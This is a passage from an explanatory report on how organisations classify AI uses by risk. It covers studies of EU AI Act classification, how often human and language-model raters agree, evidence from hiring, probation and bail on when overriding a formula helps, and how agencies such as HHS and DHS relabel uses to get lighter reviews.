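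Schnitzer and colleagues did not score the verdicts against correct answers, so these results don't show how often the verdicts were right. Participants also brought their own systems, so the study did not compare several people's verdicts on the same system. Its conclusion that examples and definitions support more consistent classification rests on clicks, ratings and the researchers' observations. The 46 people who reported no difficulty may have found the questions easy, or they may have misread "safety component" without knowing it.

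Several public tools also classify AI uses, including the EU AI Act Compliance Checker and the TÜV AI Risk Navigator. Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation of any of them.

### Uses that trained analysts could not place

Trained analysts with time to think also cannot always classify an AI system. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Its staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions, and put each through four questions based on drafts of the Act. They classed 19 systems (18 per cent) as high-risk, 44 (42 per cent) as low-risk and one as possibly banned. They could not tell whether the other 42 (40 per cent) were high-risk, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

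The share of unclear cases varied widely by business function. In human resources, nine of ten systems were clearly high-risk, and in marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were clearly low-risk, but in accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Much of the uncertainty came from a few undefined phrases. For example, the draft covered systems that allocate "tasks" to workers but did not explain how allocating a task differs from recommending one. It also covered safety components, but it was unclear whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair is part of the machine.

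appliedAI wanted to influence the negotiations, which were still going on, and uncertainty was its main argument for clearer and narrower wording. By its own account, the European institutions thought that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower class. So the 40 per cent may be on the high side. It does, however, show how often a motivated group of specialists felt unable to give a verdict when the option of "unclear" was open to them. The participants in Delft had to pick a class.

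Three years later, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups with 2,451 uses between them, based on descriptions from the companies' websites. It classified each startup by its highest-risk use. Reviewers could not classify 69 startups, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, they classed 142 as high-risk, 147 as subject to transparency duties and 270 as low-risk, and found no banned uses.

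The reasons for failure had partly changed. Many of the 69 were unclear because a fact was missing. One startup sells software that monitors lithium-ion batteries, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Another tracks human movement from video, and it is unclear from its website whether the system can also identify the people it films. The class of other uses depends on their setting. Software that plans shifts from the expected number of customers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

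The drop from 40 to 11 per cent doesn't show that the law became clearer, because the two studies used different samples and procedures. In the later study, when one or both of the two reviewers disagreed with a proposed class, they discussed it and chose the one that seemed "most reasonable", so some of the 559 settled cases are doubtful too. The reviewers also left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would have moved some uses out of the high-risk class. The institute did not publish how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would have been the best evidence available on how reliably experts apply the final Act.

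The institute's main finding, that a quarter of startups are high-risk, is compatible with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be, because the first figure is a share of startups and the second a share of applications. If every startup had four uses, and each use had an independent 7 per cent chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of startups would have at least one high-risk use. The actual share of high-risk uses is probably above 7 per cent, because one company's products tend to resemble each other, but the study doesn't report it.

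### An exact formula with inexact inputs

Rubrics, which score a case on set scales, might do better than flowcharts because a small difference in one score need not change the verdict. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested a rubric for AI security in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. The rubric measures how well a software project is protected against attacks, not whether a use is acceptable, but it is structured like a scored questionnaire. An assessor examines specified files and scores each security control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), and a formula then calculates how feasible various attacks would be.

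Huang and colleagues tested the formula itself, using software to search every possible combination of scores for a case in which the formula would give no answer, or would rate an attack as easier after a defence improved. They checked 302 such conditions and found no violation.

The scores that go into the formula can differ between assessors. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects and gave the same score in 18 of 30 instances (60 per cent), with 11 matches for one project and 7 for the other. Their scores were within one step of each other in 29 instances. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.73 when large mismatches counted much more than small ones.

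Most disagreements between the two assessors arose when a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that the project enforced it. One assessor might give credit for the description while the other wanted proof. When they scored one project on scanning code for vulnerabilities, the first gave 0 and the second gave 2.

Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the results because nearly all of them are a single step. But a step from 0 to 1 can matter more than the others, because their formula treats an attack as fully feasible whenever a core defence is missing. Of the 12 disagreements, 7 were about whether a control existed at all. The same problem arises in the foundation's questionnaire when staff disagree about whether skimming an essay counts as reading it.

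Agreement between raters seems to depend more on the question than on the format. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. They agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.69, though individual pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most on documentation requirements, which leave little doubt about what a provider has to produce, and least on the category that required knowledge of how AI systems fail. The raters had similar professional backgrounds, and according to the paper, their agreement does not show that they read the law correctly.

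### Do language models apply the rules more consistently?

When people interpret the same question differently, one possible remedy is to have a language model answer it. The appliedAI Institute for Europe tried this with its startups' AI uses. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, classified each use from the same long prompt, and the institute took the class with the most votes. Two human reviewers then checked the results. The table compares the models' vote with the reviewers' final classification.

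| Class after human review | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The vote matched the reviewers in 501 of 559 cases (89.6 per cent), far better than the Delft participants did on much easier cases. Nearly all its errors were overly cautious. It identified every startup that the reviewers considered high-risk, but they disagreed with 55 of its 197 high-risk labels. This may be partly because the study assigns each startup the highest risk class among its uses, so one false alarm can misclassify the whole company. With four uses per startup, a false alarm on 5 per cent of uses would misclassify about 19 per cent of low-risk startups, close to the 18 per cent in the table.

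The 89.6 per cent figure is probably too high. The reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. The institute also rewrote the prompt when the models kept getting certain kinds of use wrong, so it partly tested the models on the cases it had used to improve them. The figure also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify.

Crowdworkers in an earlier study, *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), were less inclined to agree with a model's labels. They saw the AI Act risk level that a language model gave each of 46 uses of phones and wearable devices, along with its reasons, and noted whether they accepted it. They all agreed on the risk level for 48 per cent of the uses. That figure isn't comparable with the 89.6 per cent, because full agreement becomes rarer as more people judge each case. Still, it suggests that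 the experts' acceptance of the models' labels might not extend to the people whom the uses affect.

A benchmark can fix the correct class in advance, which avoids the problem of reviewers who have already seen the answer. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four classes. They then gave a different, fairly small model the relevant articles of the Act and had it classify the descriptions. They scored its answers by F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of the cases it puts in that class that belong there.

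The model scored 0.87 on banned uses and 0.85 on high-risk ones, but only 0.65 on limited-risk and 0.45 on minimal-risk uses. It correctly identified 29 per cent of the minimal-risk systems and put many of the rest one class too high. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the way the Act is written, since it lists the banned and high-risk uses and leaves whatever remains to the lower classes. No passage makes a spam filter minimal-risk, for example. It belongs to that class because it meets none of the criteria for the others.

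The benchmark's labels are also open to doubt, particularly for the lower risk classes. Davvetas and colleagues define limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, but that article sets requirements for high-risk systems (*AIReg-Bench*, 2025). Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore be due to questionable labels. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions, such as one of a system that manipulates social media to influence how people vote, could belong to two classes, and that legal experts still need to check the data.

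Both studies measure accuracy against an answer key, and neither shows how consistent the models are. The best evidence on consistency comes from medicine. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three models from different companies apply the same rubric to 1,200 chatbot answers to patients' questions. The rubric defines six categories of risky language and gives examples of severity 1, 3 and 5 for each.

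| Category | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that must not be combined | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-risk medications | 0.19 |

Doshi concludes that models agree when the wording of an answer settles the matter, as a number followed by "mg" does, and disagree when the category needs clinical judgment. This matches the results from human raters of the Act's requirements. But this explanation is incomplete. The category with the lowest agreement comes with a published list of medications, and the one for overconfident claims comes with a list of words, such as "may" and "possibly", that excuse a claim. These lists did not make the rules explicit, because it was still hard to decide when to apply them. The judges had to decide whether an answer mentioned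 a drug only for information or as part of advice, and how close a "may" had to be to the claim it softened.

Doshi's rubric sets an answer's overall risk to the highest severity in any category. The models' agreement on overall risk (alpha) was 0.48, lower than on any of the four categories where they agreed reasonably well. One disputed category can decide the overall risk in such a rubric, as one disputed answer can decide the result of a flowchart.

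These figures compare different models. An organisation that used only one would see no disagreement because it would have no other verdicts to compare. At the settings Doshi used, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same text, so it should add little noise of its own. But if the organisation switched to another company's model, some verdicts would change even though its AI uses hadn't. Every model in these studies is at least a generation old. Newer models may well interpret the law more accurately, but that wouldn't settle what counts as advice. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies agreed even less than Doshi's models did, though they used a different rubric and rated different replies.

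No study appears to have compared how often people agree with each other and how often language models agree with each other when both classify the same AI uses with the same rule.

### Rules without a test

Most of the rules that organisations use have no such evidence behind them. Some schools and universities mark assignments red, amber or green to show how much AI students may use. There seems to be no published controlled test in which teachers or students judge the same uses of AI with and without these scales. If the pattern in the other studies holds, teachers and students would agree on red and green and differ on amber, where a student may use AI for some purposes but not others, but that is only a guess. Nor does anyone seem to have published a test in which several officials complete Canada's questionnaire for the same project, or apply the US presumption list to the same workflow.

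The newest studies of the AI Act mostly don't measure how people classify AI uses with a flowchart or rubric. AIReg-Bench tests whether models can assess a system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, a question that arises only after someone has classified the system. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a challenge that scored AI assistants' answers to questions about the Act, partly on whether they cited the provisions the organisers expected.

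*VERA* (2026) compared people with and without a tool, though the tool was a dashboard for assessing language-model systems under the Act rather than a classification rule. Fourteen people began the test and ten finished, nine of them AI researchers at the same institution. As in Delft, they worked without the tool first. Half were meant to start with one set of cases and half with the other, but because of the dropouts, eight of the ten who finished had started with the same set. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets could therefore look like an effect of the dashboard.

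## Should people be able to overrule the rule?

A rule could give a plainly wrong verdict in a particular case even if everyone answered its questions the same way. Meehl, whose book did so much for the reputation of formulas, also gave the standard example of when to ignore one. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and temperament. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, it would no longer be sensible to expect him to go.

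The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. If nobody in the sample had one, the researchers could not have estimated its effect. But everyone knows from other experience that people with a broken leg tend to stay at home, so a person can use that fact without an estimate.

The foundation could meet such a case too. Its newsletter translator scores below four on the questionnaire and gets a light review. If the vendor admits that hackers copied its customers' files last week, the foundation should review the tool more closely, even though the questionnaire has no question about break-ins. A model that gains an ability nobody foresaw when writing the questions would be another such case.

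### Why people see too many broken legs

Real exceptions are hard to pick out. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who overrides it in 20 random cases will, on average, turn 16 right answers into wrong ones and correct 4 wrong ones. To break even, they must choose cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the formula is right 90 per cent of the time, they must choose cases with five times its usual error rate.

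A broken leg easily passes this test because it is a plain fact that nearly determines the outcome and isn't already in the formula. Most reasons for an override are weaker. Every case looks unusual to someone who knows it well, and a vivid detail may have little to do with the outcome.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. One of their examples was a study by Leli and Filskov, who asked clinicians to diagnose brain impairment from test results. A statistical rule was right in 83 per cent of new cases, and experienced clinicians in 58 per cent. When they were shown the rule's result, the experienced clinicians reached 75 per cent, but they would have done better by always following the rule.

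### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) is the most detailed study of overrides at work. It covers 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

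Staff turnover was the firms' main problem, since the median worker spent the first weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. The firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25 per cent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired a yellow while a green went unhired, or a red while a yellow or green went unhired. Suppose a manager has ten green and five yellow applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. Eight greens went unhired, so the one yellow hire makes eight exceptions. The maximum is 30, from hiring three yellows, so the exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27 per cent. The average across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22 per cent.

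Workers stayed about 6 per cent less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher, even compared with workers hired by managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

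Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired them in a later month. These greens stayed 14 per cent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. They also stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, because workers hired by managers who made more exceptions produced no more per hour.

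The study was observational, and its data show who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

A bigger doubt is whether the finding carries over to more complex decisions. Hoffman and colleagues point to research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed things that CVs and other measures didn't capture. Assessing a proposed AI use is probably more like reviewing a scientific proposal than hiring for a call centre.

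### Probation officers, judges and hotline workers

US federal probation officers score each person they supervise on 15 factors, and the total determines which of four levels of supervision the person gets. An officer who thinks the level is wrong for someone can formally override it. The officer has to justify the change in writing or show that the person belongs to a listed group, such as people convicted of sex offences. In both cases, a supervisor has to approve.

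Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people who entered this system between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them (10.6 per cent), and about 99 per cent of these overrides raised it. Among the people with overrides, the original levels predicted arrest within two years with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the adjusted levels. The overrides therefore removed about two-thirds of the original levels' advantage over chance (0.5).

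Much of this loss came from policy rather than from officers' judgment of individuals. Officers moved 93 per cent of the people with sex offence overrides to the highest level, which left the scale almost unable to rank them, and the AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary overrides, which are closer to spotting a relevant fact that the scale misses, lowered the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63.

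The officers' reasons partly explain why even these overrides did not help. The most common reason, which officers gave in a quarter of the discretionary cases, was drug or alcohol abuse. This was already part of the instrument's score, so the officers were counting it twice.

Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make the officers' judgment look worse than it was. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15 per cent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But that rate could not have changed, because both sets of levels cover the same people. An earlier federal study that they cite is better evidence. It found that people with overrides were arrested about as often as others with the same original level. Either the officers had no special insight, or the extra supervision happened to cancel out the extra risk they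 had noticed.

Several studies have examined overrides of a Canadian family of instruments that score factors such as criminal history, work and friends. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) covers adults on probation or released from custody. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers the Ontario version. Two 2023 studies cover the version used with young people. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, by Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, is from Quebec, and *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* has a larger sample.

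| Study | People | Share overridden | Share of overrides upwards | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |
| Parent and colleagues | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No better |
| *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* | 1,259 | 10.8% | – | At chance level where officers overrode |
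| *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* | – | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |

Guay and Parent's sample is the only one in the table with mostly downward overrides, and upward and downward overrides gave different results. A study that combines them could therefore hide a useful kind of override.

The decision to override also seems unreliable. In 2007, Hanson and colleagues reported that researchers re-rated the files of 92 people convicted of sex offences, using an instrument that clinicians had already applied to them. Agreement was acceptable on every item except whether to override, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.15.

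Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to estimate it. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

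Some people can tell when a case is an exception to the rule, but it is hard to know who they are without a record of their decisions. Grove and Meehl imagine a hundred clinicians, of whom one or two beat the formula, and ask what would entitle a particular clinician to claim to be among them. An organisation could let people override the rule only if their past overrides had turned out well. To do this for AI uses, it would first have to record how those uses turned out.

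People can also defer too readily. Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. An official who approves an AI use that a questionnaire rated low-risk has the same protection.

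A child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania provides the best evidence for overrides. Call workers there saw a computed risk score for each report of possible maltreatment, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the probation officers, the call workers were correcting an error in the inputs. Someone who knows that the foundation's readers skim the essays could likewise correct a questionnaire that says the readers read each essay independently.

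### Rating the factors but keeping the last word

People override a rule after it has produced a result. In structured judgment, there is no result to override, because people rate a fixed set of factors and then decide for themselves. Psychologists and psychiatrists have used this method for decades to assess the risk of violence.

Their best-known guide is the HCR-20. An assessor considers 20 factors. Ten come from the person's history, such as past violence and problems at work, five concern their present state, such as violent thoughts, and five concern their future circumstances, such as where they will live. The assessor judges whether each factor is present, partly present or absent, and how much it matters for this person. The assessor then describes what violence the person might commit, against whom, and what would prevent it, and only after that gives an overall rating of low,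 moderate or high. The HCR-20 has no formula or cutoff, so one alarming fact, such as a detailed plan to kill someone, can justify a high rating.

Researchers can compare this rating with a formula that adds up the scores for the 20 factors. Reviews, some by people who helped write the guide, have found that the two predict violence about equally well. Structure seems to matter more in predicting sexual reoffending. In 2009, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon combined 118 samples of people convicted of sex offences and found that formulas were the most accurate, unaided judgment the least, and structured judgment in between.

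Structure also helps in hiring. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions about the job, and the interviewer scores each answer against examples of good and bad ones. Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured interviews correlate 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The organisation can then add up the scores or let a person decide. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas did better than experts working from the same information, which suggests adding up the scores.

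Intuition can be useful if it comes after separate ratings. Kahneman's interviewers in the Israeli Army scored each recruit on six traits, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. By Kahneman's account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, this score predicted performance as well as the sum of the six ratings did, although interviewers' earlier impressions had been nearly useless.

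Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony built on this in 2019 with the mediating assessments protocol, the method that MIT Sloan Management Review recommended to company boards. Different people assess different factors without knowing each other's results, and where possible they rate the option against comparable ones. The board discusses the assessments one at a time before it considers the decision.

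For the essay scorer, one member of the foundation's committee could assess the evidence of accuracy and another the ease of appeal. Dividing the assessments stops a member who likes the tool from rating everything generously, as may have happened with the psychiatrists whose ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm were almost identical. The first member might report that the evidence is weaker than for four of the five tools the foundation already uses, rather than calling it "good". There appears to be no controlled test of the protocol on business strategy or AI uses, so the case for it rests mainly on research into interviews.

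### Letting people adjust a formula

Even if overrides usually make predictions worse, forbidding them may lead people to avoid the formula altogether. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014) showed that people who have watched a formula make forecasts are less willing to rely on it, even if they have seen it do better than a human forecaster. People lose confidence in a formula faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

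This aversion is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate, and professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Both conditions for weaker reliance apply to many of the staff who apply a rule for AI uses, since they are experts and their alternative to the rule is their own judgment.

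People may be more willing to use a rule if they can adjust its output slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and could choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect formula. They were considerably more likely to choose the formula if they could modify its forecasts, and their accuracy improved as a result. This held even when the researchers severely limited the changes. People seemed to want some control, but giving them more of it made little difference.

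Letting people adjust a formula's answers can reduce the average error even if the adjustments make those answers less accurate. Suppose the formula is wrong by 10 points on average and people's own judgments by 15. If 40 per cent of people use the formula when they can't change it, the average error is 13 points. If the right to adjust raises that share to 70 per cent but the adjustments add a point to the formula's error, the average is 12.2.

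The foundation could let staff change a questionnaire score by one point if they gave a reason. For the essay scorer, this could trigger a full review but not prevent one, because a score of three could rise to four, which requires a review, while a five could only fall to four. Participants in these studies were forecasting numbers, so it isn't certain that letting people adjust a score would make them more willing to accept a verdict on a tool. If an organisation makes the rule compulsory, aversion to it matters mainly because reluctant staff may answer the questions carelessly.

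### Three designs for AI uses

A rule can allow a use, refuse it, or refer it to people who decide case by case. The foundation could allow the opening-hours chatbot, refuse any tool that infers religion, and refer the essay scorer. It could also refer any use when two members of staff give different answers to the same question, or when someone answers "unsure".

How much to refer depends on how good the reviewers are. Take a wrong refusal as costing 1 unit and a wrong approval as costing 9, as before, and suppose a review takes staff time worth 0.2. If a use has a probability *p* of serious harm, allowing it costs 9*p* on average and refusing it costs 1 − *p*. If reviewers are wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, harmful and harmless alike, referring it costs

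*0.2 + e × (9p + 1 − p)*.

Referral is worthwhile when this is the smallest of the three.

| Reviewers are wrong | Refer when the probability of serious harm is |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 to 80 per cent |
| One time in five | 5 to 23 per cent |
| One time in three | 8 to 13 per cent |
| Half the time | Never |

If reviewers were always right, the rule should settle only the clearest cases. If they do no better than chance, as most of the judges did when they overrode the algorithm, referring cases to them wastes time. Nobody has measured how often committees are wrong about AI uses, and few organisations could estimate *p*, so the table can show which factors matter but not where to set the limits.

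Too wide a band of unclear cases also overwhelms the reviewers. When appliedAI's analysts could call a system's risk class unclear, they did so for 40 per cent of systems. Reviewing that many would be a heavy load for a department with few specialists.

A rule that refers its hard cases to a committee will look more accurate than it is, as Burgess's psychiatrists probably did when they set doubtful cases aside. Suppose the rule decides 80 of 100 proposals and gets four wrong, and the committee gets six of the other 20 wrong. The rule is wrong in only 5 per cent of the cases it decides, but the whole procedure makes ten mistakes. A rule that decided all 100 and made nine mistakes would be better, if the mistakes were equally bad.

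Another design lets staff override the verdict only towards more scrutiny. They could send the newsletter translator to full review because of the break-in, but couldn't excuse the essay scorer from one. This blocks the overrides that an organisation keen on a tool has most reason to make, and a mistaken override wastes time instead of letting a harmful use through. The probation data are discouraging, and they are the closest thing to a test of this design because nearly all the federal overrides were upwards.

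Suppose the foundation's staff send 20 extra uses a year to full review, at 15 hours each. If 10 per cent of these would do serious harm, and a full review always detects it, the foundation finds two harmful uses a year for 300 hours of work. If the staff choose no better than chance and only 1 per cent would do serious harm, it finds one every five years, for 1,500 hours. The foundation should therefore require staff who request a full review to give a specific fact that the questionnaire omits, and refuse any reason the questionnaire already scores.

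When a use reaches a committee, members could write down their ratings before discussing them. Averaging five members' ratings cuts the noise to 45 per cent of one member's if their errors are independent, but only to 77 per cent if hearing one another first makes their errors correlate at 0.5. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people who saw others' answers to factual questions gave more similar answers, but the group did not become more accurate. Discussion still lets members share facts, so Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend in their 2021 book *Noise* that members estimate, discuss and then estimate again.

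No controlled study seems to have tested any of these designs on decisions about AI uses. The table shows where the nearest evidence comes from.

| Design | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, refuse or refer | Emergency medicine, where some rules clear patients and send the rest for a scan | Few missed cases at a low cutoff, but many needless scans |
| Override only towards more scrutiny | Probation, where officers chose to override mostly upwards | Worse prediction |
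| Small adjustments to the score | Paid forecasting experiments | More people used the formula, and accuracy improved |
| Rate set factors, then decide | Violence risk and hiring | Better than unaided judgment, and sometimes as good as a formula |
| Independent ratings before discussion | Experiments with factual questions | Kept errors from converging |
| Limit on the number of overrides | Economic theory only | Can be the best policy under some conditions |

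## How do organisations get around the rules?

Organisations can get around a rule by gaming it, which means changing the description, scope or label of an AI use to get a lighter verdict without lowering its risk. The staff who describe a proposed use usually want the tool, and a lighter verdict saves them work. They can't change the rule's points or list, but they can change the answers that produce the verdict, so they don't need permission to override it. This rarely requires a lie. An official who can choose between two defensible words will be tempted by the one that leads to less paperwork.

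Most of the formulas that beat experts were used where people had little chance or reason to get around them. A Minnesota student in 1939 could not improve their school rank by describing it differently, and the clerk who used the equation gained nothing by predicting high marks.

Two writers described the general problem in the 1970s. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. When nothing depended on the wording, a tool that officials described as "prioritising" cases probably carried more risk than one they described as "extracting data". Once the word "prioritising"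 triggers a review, fewer people will write it, and a reader can infer less from its absence.

### Ways to get a lighter verdict

If nobody reads each essay independently, the essay scorer gets five points on the foundation's questionnaire, and four are enough to trigger a full review.

Staff could reword the proposal to describe the scorer as a tool that "summarises essays and highlights evidence for each criterion". If they then answer that a summary doesn't affect who receives money, the score drops to three. Readers may still rank applicants by counting the highlights, though.

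They could also split the tool. One part gives each essay five marks, and gets three points if staff answer that marks alone don't award money. The other part adds up the marks and ranks the applicants. This part gets two points for affecting money, none for personal information because applicants now appear only as numbers, and none for the lack of a human reader if staff answer that a person checks the ranking. Both parts get a light review, and the applicants get the same treatment as before.

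A simple way to get around the rules is to claim that a person decides. Answering that someone reads each essay independently takes two points off the total, whether that person spends ten minutes or ninety seconds on it. If a tool on trial faces fewer requirements, an organisation can call its use a "pilot" and still have the tool score every essay for a year. If an official decides how a use is classified, as under the American "principal basis" test, the official can change the classification without changing the description. An organisation can also skip the form altogether.

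All of these changes except the last can also be made honestly. If the vendor removes the scores, or a reader really does mark each essay first, the risk has fallen and the lighter verdict is right. The paperwork looks the same whether or not the change is honest.

### What US agencies reported for 2025

The best place to look for organisations gaming the rules is the inventory of AI uses that most US federal agencies must publish every year. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's consolidated file, lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. They presumed another 110 were high-impact, then decided they were not.

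| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

HHS reported more AI uses than any other agency, and it deals with health, benefits and vulnerable children. If it had labelled uses "high-impact" at the government's average rate, it would have had 55. The year before, it gave four uses the Biden administration's equivalent labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". None of those four has the new label, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

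One of the four belonged to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, the HHS office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children. The office receives hundreds of "notice of concern" forms a day about the safety of children it has released, and had built up a backlog. HHS's 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, describes an AI that would turn the text of each form into structured data and recommend which of the most critical notices staff should review first, without making decisions itself. HHS labelled this use safety-impacting.

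The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under another title, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data". It describes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but doesn't mention prioritising. HHS presumed this use to be high-impact, then decided it wasn't, reasoning that the tool is narrowly focused on extraction and its outputs aren't a principal basis for decisions.

FedScoop could not establish whether the two entries describe the same project. If they do, and the office dropped the recommendations, the tool became less risky and the new label may well be correct. But staff with a backlog might now sort the forms by the fields the AI extracts, in which case the AI would still influence which child's case they open first and only the description would have changed. The public entry doesn't show which happened.

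HHS has also planned a real version of the foundation's essay scorer, called "Scholarship Insight". It would use generative AI to review essays for two federal scholarship schemes, the National Health Service Corps and the Nurse Corps, and "do the first cut at scoring". It was another of the four uses with a risk label in 2024. In 2025 HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact, so the department did not have to publish a reason for not treating it as high-impact. The tool was not yet in operation, so it had not harmed any applicants.

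### Who counts as deciding

Agencies justify many of the lighter labels by saying that a person makes the decision. OMB told agencies to assess a tool's output whether or not a person oversees it, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). OMB's test covers output that is "a" principal basis for a decision, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, reads as an important factor, not necessarily the predominant one. Homeland Security nevertheless applied the phrase narrowly, even under the earlier rules.

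The Department of Homeland Security accounts for 49 of the 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then decided were not. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes one of them, ELITE, software from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers decide which neighbourhoods to raid. The department says ELITE is not high-impact because its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals.

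OPM's August 2026 memorandum officially endorsed this reasoning for hiring. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that the guidance was for "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if a person signs the decision (both quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

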